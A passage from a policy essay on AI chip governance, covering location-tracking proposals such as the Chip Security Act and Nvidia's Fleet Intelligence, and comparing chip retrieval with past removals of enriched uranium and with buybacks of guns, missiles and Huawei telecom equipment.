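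Avellar and Grunewald rate the likely effectiveness of return requests as high, while the CSET team found mail-in inspections insufficiently secure. CSET's finding seems more accurate for a determined smuggler. He might be able to retrieve one chip within 48 hours, since a flight from Shenzhen to Singapore takes about four hours, or he could put the right serial number on a different chip. Faking responses to hundreds of simultaneous requests would be harder. Avellar and Grunewald would also require an established shipping company, so that the holder could not easily post the chip from elsewhere.

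### What Nvidia already offers

In December 2025 Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, software that lets customers monitor their chips across data centers. Nvidia confirmed to Reuters that the tool could indicate which country a chip was in, but would not say whether it could prevent smuggling (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). Avellar and Grunewald write that Nvidia is developing location checks based on the delay in messages to its own servers, and that these checks will reportedly appear first on Blackwell chips.

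Fleet Intelligence is optional. It relies on a program that the operator installs and, as Rajaraman and colleagues point out, can also disable or remove. The tool can help an honest company notice that its servers have moved, but a dishonest one can choose not to use it.

Nvidia's public position has shifted somewhat. In *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), Huang told the Senate Banking Committee on December 3 that the company had deployed Fleet Intelligence "to help detect and prevent chip smuggling." He added that no company could stop smuggling alone. That falls short of endorsing compulsory checks. In March, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, had called such requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible."

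Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman from Illinois, says that Nvidia's representatives were much more confident in private. Newsroom America, summarizing an interview he gave to MIT Technology Review, quotes him describing their reaction as "yeah, of course we can do this." His account is weak evidence on its own, because he co-sponsors the bill that would require tracking, Nvidia put nothing in writing and the company did not respond to the magazine. But the H100 demonstration and Nvidia's development work also suggest that tracking is feasible. Foster plans a stricter bill next year that would require a license to operate advanced chips, with the license verified before the chips could connect.

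### The Chip Security Act

Foster co-sponsors the Chip Security Act, which members of both parties introduced in May 2025. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42–0 in March 2026. The committee's version, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman 2026), would give the Commerce Department one year after enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" on covered chips. The mechanism would have to allow reliable verification of whether a chip had been illegally diverted, as far as practicable and with techniques available at enactment.

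The bill lets Commerce choose pings, on-site audits or another listed option, and Newsroom America says that company attestations are among the choices. A signed statement from the holder would add little protection against a smuggler who already forges export documents, so much of the bill's value depends on what Commerce chooses.

The requirement would apply to chips that are "exported, reexported, or in-country transferred to or within a foreign country." It does not seem to cover a chip that is already in a Malaysian data center and stays there. If the owner sold that chip to another Malaysian company after the rule took effect, the sale would probably count as a transfer and make the chip subject to the requirement. The bill would cover older chips gradually, as they were lawfully transferred. Smugglers would ignore the requirement, but the lack of a working mechanism might then give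 investigators grounds for an additional charge.

Commerce would also have to write a rule within a year requiring reports when a mechanism failed to confirm that a chip was still in a permitted place, or when there was evidence of tampering. It would have two years to assess stronger mechanisms and up to two more to require them. The first version of the bill, from 2025, allowed 180 days for the basic requirement and one year for the assessment. Rehman, a blogger who writes that she has no legal experience, objects that it could now take about four years to require stronger mechanisms. She also wants random inspections instead of the "periodic" ones in the text, because advance warning lets a holder move incriminating equipment. Iraq repeatedly moved equipment around Baghdad, which supports her argument.

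Congress may pass the Chip Security Act as part of the annual defense bill. By mid-October, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed their own version of the defense bill (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). The chip measures were still under negotiation in November. On December 3, Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott signaled support for a group of chip bills that committee members wanted in the final package, according to Politico reporting relayed by Political Wire (*Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). Congress had not enacted the Chip Security Act by December 5, and negotiators could still change its wording.

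### Objections to compulsory tracking

The R Street Institute, a Washington think tank that favors limited government, argues that tracking would make chips less secure. Ping checks would add a communication path to the part of the chip that protects customers' data, and a flaw there could expose confidential work. Attackers could also overload or manipulate the landmark servers. The CSET report envisions 39 to 500 of these servers.

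The added risk depends on the design. The chip already signs statements about its identity for customers who request them, and a ping needs to carry little more than a random number. But a flaw in firmware that every exported chip had to run would affect all of them at once, so an independent party should test the firmware before any mandate. An attack on the servers could stop data centers around the world if missed replies shut chips down, but would be less serious if they led only to an inquiry.

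Foreign buyers may also see tracking as American surveillance. After the bill appeared in 2025, Chinese authorities questioned Nvidia about the security of its chips, and the company replied that they contained no kill switches or backdoors. Transformer notes that timed pings don't require kill switches or backdoors and reveal only an approximate location. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the bill, says companies would hold the location data and notify the government only if they had credible evidence of diversion or tampering.

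That reply is only partly reassuring. Rehman points out that the committee's version would allow, but not require, Commerce to record where each exported chip is and who uses it. A foreign owner may reasonably assume that Commerce would keep those records. Under an international agreement, other governments could run their own landmark servers, because the speed-of-light calculation is the same for everyone. They would still have to trust that Nvidia had issued each key to only one chip.

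Tech Policy Press contends that real-time tracking is not feasible at scale because chips sit inside layers of equipment that outsiders cannot see into. This argument is weaker against pings, which need only an occasional reply. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund points to the bill's option of on-site audits for data centers that stay offline. Audits cost more and would require repeated visits.

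Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace told Transformer in 2025 that location checks make sense only if Washington wants to restrict China's access to chips. Washington has since licensed H200s for approved Chinese buyers, so a location check that places a chip in Shenzhen no longer proves the chip was smuggled. Even if the chip matched a license, the check would not show whether the approved buyer was using it.

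## Removing material from other states by agreement

Pings, satellites and inspectors can show a government where hardware is, but removing it from another country without a war requires that country's consent. Governments have obtained this consent for highly enriched uranium (HEU) dozens of times since the 1990s. South Africa and Iran refused, and their reasons are at least as useful to a planner as the successes.

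### How HEU reached dozens of countries

In his "Atoms for Peace" speech in December 1953, President Eisenhower proposed sharing civilian nuclear technology. Over the following decades the United States and the Soviet Union, and on a smaller scale Britain, France and China, supplied research reactors or their fuel to universities and institutes around the world. These reactors produce neutrons for experiments rather than electricity, and some also make isotopes for hospitals.

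Suppliers at first sent mostly low-enriched fuel. From the 1960s many switched to fuel with 80 or 90 percent U-235, which can be used in bombs, because laboratories wanted the more intense stream of neutrons that a small core of such fuel produces.

India's 1974 nuclear test, which used plutonium from a research reactor, made the US government more cautious, and in 1978 the Energy Department began developing low-enriched fuel for reactors that ran on HEU. Uranium enriched to 19.75 percent, just under the HEU threshold, contains so much less U-235 than uranium enriched to 93 percent that a reactor needs about 4.7 times as much of it to have the same amount of U-235. Engineers had to develop much denser fuels to fit that uranium in the same core, and a few of the most powerful reactors still run on HEU because no dense enough fuel is ready for them.

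A removal usually goes through five steps:

1. The operator converts the reactor to low-enriched fuel, or shuts it down for good.
2. The governments agree on who pays, who takes the waste and who is liable for an accident. Every country along the route also has to give permission.
3. Technicians pack the fuel. Fresh fuel is only weakly radioactive and can travel by air in fairly light containers. Used fuel needs a shielded cask weighing many tons, and a crane that can lift it.
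4. A convoy, ship or aircraft takes the fuel to the receiving country, under guard.
5. The receiving country stores the uranium or blends it down, which means mixing it with uranium that contains little U-235 until the mixture is useless for a bomb.

Operators had little reason to take these steps if nobody would accept the old fuel. The United States stopped accepting used HEU fuel at the end of 1988 and resumed only in 1996, so operators willing to return their fuel during those years had to keep it.

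### What the programs removed

The National Nuclear Security Administration, part of the Energy Department, runs these removals. It reports that since 1996 it and its predecessors have removed more than 7,350 kilograms of HEU and plutonium from dozens of countries or confirmed its disposal, an average of about 245 kilograms a year (NNSA, 2026). The total includes some material that holders diluted at home instead of sending abroad.

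Russia took back fuel of Soviet origin under a joint program that began in 2002. When the last 5 kilograms left Uzbekistan in 2015, NNSA counted more than 2,200 kilograms returned and 11 countries cleared of Russian-origin HEU. Across all its programs, NNSA counted 28 countries and Taiwan as free of HEU. China later accepted about a kilogram each from small reactors in Ghana and Nigeria.

NNSA described the 2,200 kilograms as enough for 88 weapons, which is exactly 2,200 divided by the IAEA's 25 kilograms. The IAEA figure counts only the U-235, so 88 is too high unless nearly all the fuel was close to weapons grade.

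The first full inventory after the failed one of 1993 found that more than 13,000 kilograms of American-origin HEU were abroad in 2013, far more than all the programs had removed from all countries by 2026. This is partly because the programs went first to places where thieves might succeed, and much of the rest was in well-guarded sites in Germany, France and Japan. The number of countries cleared of HEU is a better measure of progress against theft than the number of kilograms removed, because a country that has given up 90 percent of a large stock may still hold enough for several bombs.

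NNSA does not give an overall cost, and what governments paid varied widely from case to case.

### What made holders agree

| Holder | What left | Where it went | What the holder got |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kazakhstan, 1994 | About 600 kg of HEU | Tennessee | Cash and aid reportedly worth $25 million to $30 million |
| Serbia (then Yugoslavia), 2002 | 48 kg of fresh HEU fuel | Russia | $5 million from a private foundation to help clean up old fuel |
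| Libya, 2004 | Centrifuge equipment; about 16 kg of HEU fuel | Tennessee; Russia | An end to most sanctions |
| Ukraine, 2010–2012 | More than 230 kg of HEU | Russia | Low-enriched fuel and a new research facility, together worth more than $60 million |
| Venezuela, 2026 | 13.5 kg of uranium in used fuel | South Carolina | No payment announced |

Kazakhstan inherited its uranium from a Soviet project to make submarine fuel. The new state had no use for the metal and little money to guard it, and American officials worried that Iran might try to buy it. A team of about 30 Americans spent several weeks packing it in secret, and military transport planes flew it to the United States. Kazakhstan wanted to be rid of the uranium and sold it for roughly $42,000 to $50,000 a kilogram, which is cheap for bomb material.

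The Vinča Institute near Belgrade, Serbia, would not release its fresh HEU unless it also got help with tons of used fuel corroding in a pool, and American law barred the State Department from paying for that cleanup. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a foundation that the media owner Ted Turner and former senator Sam Nunn had set up the year before, contributed $5 million. Without that money, neither side could have resolved the conflict between the institute's condition and American law. The fresh HEU was removed first, and the used fuel followed in 2010.

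Libya's case is the closest to AI chips because most of what it gave up was equipment. Muammar Gaddafi's government had bought designs and parts for uranium centrifuges from the smuggling network of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan. In December 2003, after secret talks with Washington and London, Libya announced that it would abandon the program. The next month a transport plane carried about 25 tons of equipment and documents to Tennessee, and a ship took a much larger load in March. Many of the centrifuge parts were still in their crates, so Libya was mostly giving up future capacity rather than a working plant. For the same reason, the roughly 600,000 H200s reportedly waiting in Hong Kong in November 2026 would be easier to recover than the same number in running data centers.

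Governments asked to hand over a strategic asset can also cite Libya's experience after its settlement as a reason to refuse. In late 2009 Libya held up its last shipment of used HEU fuel for about a month, complaining that the Americans had been slow to deliver what they promised. In 2011 a NATO air campaign helped rebels overthrow Gaddafi, who was killed. North Korea's foreign ministry said at the time that Libya had been tricked into disarming.

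Ukraine's president, Viktor Yanukovych, promised at a summit in Washington in April 2010 to give up all HEU by the next summit in 2012. The last shipment left in March 2012, just before that meeting. The public deadline helped, and so did the United States, which supplied low-enriched fuel and paid for a new neutron source in Kharkiv so that physicists there could continue their research. Russian shelling damaged that facility in 2022, years after the Kharkiv institute's HEU had been removed.

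Replacement fuel sometimes worked better than the highly enriched uranium (HEU) it replaced. At an institute in Almaty, Kazakhstan, engineers developed a denser low-enriched fuel that made the reactor more capable than it had been on HEU, according to The Times of Central Asia's *US helps Kazakhstan research institute remove all of its highly enriched uranium* (2017). The reactor was converted early in 2017, and the last HEU left in September. An operator whose replacement fuel already works risks little by handing over the old fuel. Even so, the cooperation at Almaty had lasted over two decades and covered little more than 200 kilograms.

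Removing material from friendly countries can also take years. Japan pledged in 2016 to return the HEU from a reactor at Kyoto University, and NNSA's *45 kilograms of highly enriched uranium safely removed from Japan* describes the removal as a multi-year campaign. Nuclear News' *NNSA removes HEU from legacy Venezuelan research reactor* (2026) mentions the removal of about 30 kilograms more from three other Japanese sites in 2022.

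### Six weeks in Venezuela

Venezuela's RV-1 reactor had been idle since 1991. The US energy secretary visited the country in February 2026, a month after American forces ousted and arrested President Nicolás Maduro. A technical team inspected the site in March, and NNSA says its staff and Venezuelan scientists removed the fuel less than six weeks after that inspection. They packed it in a cask, drove it 100 miles to a port and loaded it onto a British ship, which reached the United States in early May.

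The shipment was very small, consisting of 20 British-supplied fuel assemblies and a few small American pieces, according to Savannah River Site's *SRS Supports NNSA in Landmark Venezuelan Fuel Receipt Mission*. The fuel went to the Savannah River Site in South Carolina, which will later recover the uranium and turn it into fuel for advanced reactors. International Panel on Fissile Materials' *HEU removed from Venezuela* (2026) puts the enrichment at "just above 20%," so the 13.5 kilograms of uranium contained about 2.7 kilograms of U-235, around a ninth of the IAEA's significant quantity. The uranium was in used fuel, and a bomb maker would first have to extract it.

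NNSA credits President Trump's leadership for finishing in months what would normally have taken years. But the engineering could have been done long before, and the United States had already shipped 56 American-origin assemblies from the same reactor in 1998 and 1999. The British fuel stayed for another 27 years, probably because it was nobody's priority and relations with Caracas soured. Six weeks is a fair estimate for the physical work at one small site with a cooperative host, but it is little help in estimating how long a planner should allow for getting the host to cooperate.

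### South Africa keeps its own

South Africa built six nuclear bombs under apartheid and dismantled them around 1990. Workers melted the uranium, cast it into ingots and stored it at Pelindaba, a nuclear research center west of Pretoria. Some of it later went into making medical isotopes. In 2009, the country converted its Safari-1 reactor to low-enriched fuel with American help. The remaining stock of about 220 kilograms then no longer had an immediate purpose, according to *Why is Pretoria so jealously guarding its fissile material?* from the Institute for Security Studies.

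President Obama wrote to President Jacob Zuma in 2011 and again in 2013, asking him to blend down South Africa's highly enriched uranium or send it to the United States in exchange for $5 million worth of low-enriched uranium. Zuma refused, CSIS reports. The offer was worth about $23,000 a kilogram, half of what Kazakhstan had received, but there is no sign that a higher price would have worked. South Africa's foreign minister said publicly that the country was "not about to be handing over any of our material to anybody," according to IOL.

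The two governments also disagreed about the danger. Center for Public Integrity's *Nuclear Waste* (2015) reports that Obama's first letter warned of a "global catastrophe" if terrorists used a nuclear weapon. South African officials called the 2007 break-in at Pelindaba by two armed groups a routine burglary, and senior diplomats told the Center that the arsenals of the nuclear powers were far more dangerous than the uranium there. Law in Action's *Weapons-Grade Uranium-S. Africa*, a blog post, relays the blunter explanation that Pretoria keeps the uranium as a "stick" with which to beat Washington for not disarming. The United States failed to remove the uranium but, according to the post, spent nearly $10 million on better security at the site.

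South Africa was willing to return some uranium. In August 2011, the month of Obama's first letter, it sent back 6.3 kilograms of HEU in used fuel that the United States had supplied, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Another Success Story in the Fight to Prevent Nuclear Terrorism* (2011). It distinguished between fuel on which a supplier had some claim and uranium that it had enriched itself. The Americans had also weakened their own position by helping to convert the reactor two years before they asked for the ingots, so South Africa already had the substitute.

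### Where Iran's uranium stands

Iran shipped about 11 tons of low-enriched uranium to Russia in December 2015, under a nuclear agreement with six major powers, and received natural uranium in return. The United States left the agreement in 2018, and Iran then gradually exceeded the agreement's limits. By June 2025 it was enriching uranium to 60 percent.

The IAEA could then count the stock precisely, because its inspectors had access to all of Iran's declared nuclear sites. *The status of Iran's uranium enrichment programme* (Murphy, 2026) gives the agency's estimate that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to up to 60 percent when the first bombs fell on June 13, 2025. If all of it were enriched to 60 percent, it would contain about 265 kilograms of U-235, or more than ten significant quantities.

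Israel and the United States bombed Iran's enrichment plants over 12 days, and IAEA inspectors have not returned to any of the bombed sites. Iran had declared another enrichment plant, at Isfahan, on June 12, and inspectors planned to visit it the next day, but the bombing began that day. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) quotes the agency's November admission that it does not know the plant's exact location or whether it contains nuclear material.

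A second American and Israeli campaign began on February 28, 2026, and struck Iran's nuclear facilities again. Since then IAEA inspectors have visited only the Bushehr power plant, according to a joint statement by the United States, Britain, France and Germany on November 19. Israel National News' *Iran's enriched uranium raises alarm as Western powers demand inspections* (2026) reports that, according to the statement, the IAEA had lacked knowledge of the HEU for about 18 months. In September the same four governments said the agency had "lost all visibility" of the stock (UK government, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran*, 2026). The IAEA can no longer conclude that Iran has not diverted any of it.

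The uranium is probably still in Iran, and much of it may not have been moved. The agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, told a Russian state outlet in July that he believed the stock was still at Iran's nuclear facilities, though he formed that belief without access to it (Sputnik's *IAEA Believes Enriched Uranium Stockpiles Stored at Iran's Nuclear Facilities* (2026)). Former officials who worked on earlier Iran talks expect checking the amount again to be a "heavy slog," according to Furlong's *Veterans Of Iran Talks Say Verification Will Be 'Heavy Slog'*.

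Washington has considered taking Iran's uranium by force. Καϊσερλίδης (2026), citing CNN, reported in June that Iran had laid mines at the sites where it kept the uranium and that Trump had put a seizure operation on hold.

The United States and Iran reached an interim deal the same month. AP's *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war, ease sanctions* (2026) reported that Iran would at minimum dilute its enriched uranium and that Washington would waive sanctions without ending them permanently. The text American officials released was looser, according to Today.Az's *US-Iran interim accord links nuclear curbs to economic revival* (2026). It committed Iran to discussing a mechanism for dealing with the uranium, with on-site dilution under IAEA supervision as the minimum, and offered talks on a $300 billion reconstruction fund. Within days, Iran said the agency could not inspect the bombed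 sites (Al-Monitor's *Iran says won't allow UN inspectors at bombed nuclear sites* (2026)). If the uranium is at those sites, the IAEA could not supervise its dilution there.

Dilution itself would be simple. The amount of blending material needed is:

blending material = HEU × (starting enrichment − target) ÷ (target − enrichment of blending material)

Iran would need about 7,400 kilograms of depleted uranium at 0.3 percent to dilute its 440.9 kilograms of uranium from 60 percent to 3.67 percent, the level the 2015 agreement allowed. This would produce about 7.8 tons of reactor fuel material. The uranium would stay in Iran, but using it for a bomb would require an enrichment plant and months of work. The Isfahan plant matters so much because inspectors would have to be sure that no enrichment plant was running.

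The deal's 60-day period for negotiating a final settlement ended in August without one. On November 11, Mohsen Rezaei, secretary of Iran's Supreme National Security Council, said that Iran "will not remove a single atom of enriched nuclear material" (RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country* (2026)). Russia had repeatedly offered to take the stock. Vesti.az's *Иран заявил об отказе передавать обогащенный уран России* quotes Rezaei's plan to use it for nuclear-powered ships and submarines, and relays a report on the Arabic channel Al Arabiya that Iran might accept 3.67 percent enrichment. As of late November 2026, Iran refuses to let the uranium leave. Dilution in Iran remains possible, but no one outside the country can confirm how much enriched uranium it has.

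Iran, Russia and China say that full inspections can resume only when attacks and threats have ended and Iran has credible guarantees against new ones. Iran's mission in Vienna adds that it has no assurance that information given to inspectors won't be used to plan the next strike. The four Western governments reply that no technical obstacle keeps the inspectors out and that a state cannot suspend its safeguards obligations. Their legal case is strong, but an attacker could use a list of sites and quantities to choose targets, so a government that asks a rival to declare its AI data centers will hear the same objection.

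### Which of the conditions hold for AI chips

In each successful removal, the material was at a few known sites, the government was willing, the holder could get a substitute if it still needed one, and some country was ready to take the material.

Chips would be physically easier to remove than uranium. Ten thousand H100s fill 1,250 eight-chip servers, which weigh about 160 tons in total at roughly 130 kilograms each. Two large cargo planes could carry them, without casks or radiation surveys. Many countries probably have only a few data centers of that size, so they may well meet the condition of having few sites. China does not. Chinese owners hold about 1.12 million H100-equivalents, excluding smuggled chips, and outsiders can name the owners of most of the world's AI chips but locate only about 15 percent of them.

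Governments' willingness to give up the chips is a bigger problem. Kazakhstan, Venezuela and Libya gave up things they were not using. Kazakhstan's uranium was left over from another state's project, Venezuela's reactor had been closed for 35 years, and much of Libya's equipment was still in boxes. AI chips are in use around the clock, and Chinese buyers have been paying three times as much for an H200 server as a year earlier. The research reactors also belonged mostly to state institutes, so a minister's signature was enough. Most AI chips belong to companies, so a government could promise to hand over its own supercomputers but would have to pass a law or pay the owners to get the rest.

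Governments might still agree if everyone gave something up. South African diplomats could dismiss the American request partly because the United States was keeping thousands of warheads. If Washington asked others to surrender chips while its own companies added millions a year, it would get much the same answer. An international limit on AI that also bound American data centers would at least remove that objection, although China and the United States would both have to agree to it.

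The uranium programs could also rely on a reactor's need for fresh fuel. The 1992 American law that ordered the failed inventory also allowed HEU exports only to reactors whose operators had agreed to convert. An installed chip needs no resupply, so its owner can ignore the supplier for years. The nearest equivalent is access to the next generation of chips, which the American rule of November 2026 already threatens to cut off for some data centers abroad. But if a country returns its old chips to qualify for new ones, it ends up with more computing power than before.

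The most important difference between the two technologies is that HEU has a substitute that separates its civilian use from its use in bombs. Low-enriched fuel still makes neutrons, but nobody can make a practical bomb from it without enriching it first. The new fuel can therefore make a reactor better, as at Almaty, without making anyone less safe. AI chips use the same arithmetic for the useful product and the dangerous one, so making a chip slower or faster affects both. Selling China the weaker H20 was an attempt at a similar substitute, and Washington has gone back and forth on whether to allow it.

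It would be easy to find a country willing to take the goods back, at least for American chips. Savannah River has to process Venezuela's fuel before anyone can use it, whereas Nvidia or a cloud company could test a returned H200 and sell it to an approved buyer, which would cover part of the cost. But the supplier has a weaker legal claim to chips than to nuclear material. Since 1978, American nuclear cooperation agreements have generally included a right to demand the return of supplied material if the partner tests a nuclear device or breaks its safeguards agreement. Chips are normally sold outright. The Commerce Department could write a similar right into future export licenses, but it would have trouble adding one to sales already made.

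Foreign suppliers have no claim to the chips that Chinese companies design and make at home. South Africa and Iran both refused to give up uranium they had enriched themselves, although South Africa returned American fuel in the same month that Obama first asked it to give up its own. Two cases are weak evidence, and both governments had other reasons to refuse, but a country is still likely to return imported chips more readily than it would give up its own. Every year of export controls gives Chinese buyers more reason to buy domestic chips.

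### Swapping chips for cloud access

Replacing a state's chips with rented computing power comes closer to the reactor bargain than replacing them with any weaker chip. The state would hand over its chips but keep the computing power, through a right to use chips in a data center elsewhere. The company running the data center would know how many chips each customer was using and for how long, could refuse any training run above an agreed limit, and could cut off a customer who broke the rules.

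The supplier could also offer more capacity than the country gave up. Each chip in Nvidia's GB200 systems does the work of about 2.3 H100s, so a country that surrendered 10,000 H100s could rent 15,000 H100-equivalents of capacity on about 6,500 newer chips. This would avoid the drawback of a trade-in as long as the limit on training runs held. Following the order used at Almaty, the country could move its work to the rented chips before shipping the old ones.

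Four problems remain, and the last two would probably rule out the swap for the holders that matter most.

The first is dependence. A reactor operator with a new core of low-enriched fuel can run it for months or years after falling out with the supplier, and look for another supplier in the meantime, whereas a cloud customer can lose access within minutes. Splitting the capacity among providers in several countries would reduce the risk, as would a contract requiring notice before any cutoff, but a country that has given up its own chips has little recourse if a provider ignores the contract.

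Protecting a customer's confidentiality makes monitoring harder. A foreign government will want proof that the provider cannot read its data, and Nvidia's confidential computing feature is meant to supply this. But the feature would also hide what the customer was computing. The provider could still detect a large training run on its own machines by counting chips and hours, but it would miss a run split among several providers unless they compared records.

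Confirming that a state has handed over all its AI chips is harder than it was for research reactor fuel, most of which IAEA inspectors had counted before anyone asked for it back. Smuggled chips are missing from lawful records, so a state could trade in its registered chips, collect its cloud allowance and keep the smuggled ones. Paying by the chip would encourage it to hand over many chips but not the last few hundred, which are the ones that matter under a strict limit on training.

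The greatest obstacle to swapping chips for rented computing is that American policy now treats renting as a way around chip controls. Washington would have to offer China access that its November 2026 licensing rule has just started to restrict. China's armed forces would also be unlikely to move classified work to a data center under foreign control, so the swap would leave out the chips that worry Washington most. It could suit a smaller country that bought its chips lawfully and mainly wants cheap computing, but such a country is the least likely to prompt a retrieval.

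## Paying owners to give hardware up

A government that wants AI chips out of use has to deal with the companies that own them, and the obvious way to persuade them is to pay them. In a buyback, a government pays people for goods they already hold and usually destroys what it collects. Governments have tried this with rifles, antiaircraft missiles and telecom equipment.

The most important choice is whether to make the buyback compulsory. In a voluntary scheme, anyone who dislikes the price can lawfully keep the item. In a compulsory one, the law bans possession and the payment is compensation. Either way, an owner who thinks only about money will sell if:

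price offered > value of keeping the item − (chance of getting caught × penalty)

A voluntary scheme has no penalty for keeping the hardware, so the price alone has to persuade owners to sell. An amnesty, a promise not to prosecute people who come forward, matters most to holders who had no right to the item and would otherwise be afraid to hand it in. A deadline discourages owners from waiting for a better offer. The government also has to decide whether sellers may buy replacements, because if they can, it may just be paying for newer equipment.

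### Australia's 650,000 guns

In April 1996 a gunman killed 35 people at Port Arthur in Tasmania. Within two weeks, Australia's federal and state governments agreed to ban most semi-automatic rifles and shotguns, and pump-action shotguns. Owners had until the end of September 1997 to hand them in for a published price. They gave up about 650,000 guns, roughly a fifth of the country's total, and received around A$300 million, a little under A$500 a gun. The federal government funded the payments with a one-year increase of 0.2 percentage points in the income tax levy that funds public health insurance. It had little choice but to pay owners, because the Australian constitution lets the federal parliament acquire property only on "just terms."

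Owners could spend the buyback money on guns that were still legal, such as bolt-action rifles. Within about 20 years, Australians had imported as many guns as the governments had destroyed, but the replacements fired more slowly. A ban on a type of item can still work when owners buy legal replacements, as long as the replacements are less dangerous.

### Buybacks without a register

New Zealand banned most semi-automatic guns in April 2019, a month after a gunman killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch. The government ran a compulsory buyback until December 20, paying 95 percent of a list price for a nearly new gun, 70 percent for a used one and 25 percent for one in poor condition. Owners handed in or permanently modified about 61,000 banned guns.

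New Zealand licensed gun owners but did not register most of their guns, so nobody knew how many banned ones there were. Estimates ran from about 55,000 to more than 170,000. The buyback could therefore have collected anywhere from about a third of them to nearly all, leaving between almost none and more than 100,000 uncollected. The country's auditor-general concluded in 2020 that there was no way to tell how effective the scheme had been. Running it cost up to NZ$35 million, almost twice the budget, on top of about NZ$100 million in compensation. New Zealand began registering guns in 2023.

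Canada's gun buyback shows what happens when owners doubt that a ban will last. Bronskill (2026), in *CP NewsAlert*, reports that Ottawa has outlawed about 2,500 types of firearm in six years and told owners to dispose of or deactivate them by October 30, 2026. Wilson (2026), in *WITHDRAW from the ASFCP*, reports that owners had declared 51,000 guns for compensation by late March, while the number the government said it would pay for had varied between 136,000 and 155,000. The Canadian Coalition for Firearm Rights published that piece to persuade owners to pull out. In October, *Find 41% Of Banned Firearms* (Blacklock's Reporter, 2026) put the share surrendered at 41 percent, which would be roughly 56,000 to 64,000 guns if it refers to the same totals. Rebel News, in *Public Safety Canada lists $58.4 million in buyback payouts*, describes an official entry for payments to individuals that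 gives no dates. The $58.4 million is less than a quarter of the roughly C$250 million that the government had set aside for these payments.

The Supreme Court of Canada agreed in March to hear a challenge to the first of the bans, and in June the government extended its amnesty. According to *Will Ottawa force gun owners to surrender firearms without pay?* (Dhaliwal, 2026), the amnesty now lasts until 90 days after the ruling, but the public safety minister said in late October that the buyback was nearing its end. An owner who waits may get to keep the gun if the court strikes down the ban, but may get nothing for it if the court upholds it. Many owners evidently prefer to take that chance. The government would have given them more reason to sell if it had ended the amnesty and the payments on the same day.

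Australia's new gun buyback began in New South Wales on November 2, 2026, after the December 2025 attack at Bondi Beach. Police said one of the gunmen legally owned six guns. The state now limits most license holders to four, according to The Straits Times' *Australia’s New South Wales to start gun buyback spurred by Bondi attack* (2026), and the state and federal governments share the cost of buying the rest. Xinhua's *Australia's NSW to launch gun buyback scheme after Bondi Beach attack* (2026) cites an estimate that the new restrictions affect up to 274,000 guns and about 50,000 license holders.

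Owners surrendered 1,949 guns in the first month and applied to hand in another 8,946, together about 4 percent of the maximum, according to Xinhua's *Almost 2,000 guns surrendered in 1st month of buyback scheme* (2026). The slow start may be partly due to the payment schedule. The state now pays up to A$1,000 a gun but will pay up to A$10,000 for more valuable guns from early 2027, so their owners have a reason to wait. Only the Australian Capital Territory, which has 23,000 guns according to CNA's *Australia's capital to join gun buyback in response to Bondi Beach attack* (2026), has joined New South Wales in the national scheme. The other states and territories have run their own schemes or ruled one out.

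### Whether gun buybacks reduced deaths

Researchers have studied Australia's first buyback more than any other and still disagree about its effects. Chapman, Alpers and colleagues (2006) counted 13 mass shootings in the 18 years before the new laws and none in the following decade. They also found that gun deaths, which were already falling, fell faster afterward. Baker and McPhedran (2007), who had ties to shooting organizations, projected the earlier trends and found that gun suicides dropped below the projection but gun homicides did not.

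Leigh and Neill (2010) were better able to isolate the buyback's effect because they compared states that gave up many guns per person with states that gave up few. They estimated that the buyback cut gun suicides by almost 80 percent. Their estimate for homicides was about as large but much less precise, because Australia had few gun homicides. In 2016 Chapman and two colleagues found that suicides and homicides without guns had also declined faster after 1996, and concluded that they could not attribute the fall in gun deaths to the laws.

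The evidence for voluntary schemes is weaker still. Many American cities have paid small sums for guns while leaving owners free to buy more. Ferrazares, Sabia and Anderson (2021) compared crime in places with and without these buybacks from 1991 to 2015 and found no reduction in gun crime. Few guns came in, and they were probably not the ones used in crimes.

### Bidding for Stinger missiles

The United States had no police power over the weapons it tried to recover in Afghanistan. From 1986, the CIA supplied Afghan fighters with Stingers, shoulder-fired missiles that can bring down aircraft, for use against Soviet forces. After the Soviet withdrawal, American officials feared that someone would fire one at an airliner. Congress gave the CIA about $10 million to buy the missiles back and added $55 million in 1993.

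The CIA has never published how many Stingers it bought back. The journalist Steve Coll reported in *Ghost Wars* (2004) that the agency had distributed about 2,300, that about 600 were still missing in 1996, and that it paid $80,000 to $150,000 for each one returned. A new Stinger had cost roughly $40,000. Spending all $65 million on missiles at the buyback prices would have recovered about 430 to 810. The political scientist Alan Kuperman judged in 1999 that the CIA had recovered only a fraction of the missing missiles.

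The offers also raised the price. A commander who learned that Washington would pay $100,000 knew his missile was worth at least that much, and he could hold out for more or sell to another buyer. Iran was among the governments that acquired Stingers. The CIA had no way to punish those who refused, so anyone who valued a missile above the latest offer kept it. A few Stingers, like a small amount of uranium, can do great harm, so the several hundred still missing remained a serious danger even if most of the others had come back.

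### Paying carriers to remove Huawei and ZTE equipment

Telecom equipment is more like an AI chip in a data center because it is in use when the government wants it gone. In 2020 Congress ordered the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the telecom regulator, to run a program paying smaller American phone and internet companies to remove, replace and destroy equipment made by the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE, which officials considered a spying risk. The program paid the cost of replacing the equipment, including labor, because the carriers could not switch off their networks while they looked for substitutes.

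Congress provided $1.9 billion. Carriers asked for about $5.6 billion, and the FCC accepted $4.98 billion of that as reasonable. With the money it had, the FCC paid carriers about 40 percent of their approved costs. The law gave each carrier a year from its first payment to finish, but many could not afford the remaining 60 percent, so the FCC kept extending deadlines and the suspect equipment stayed in service.

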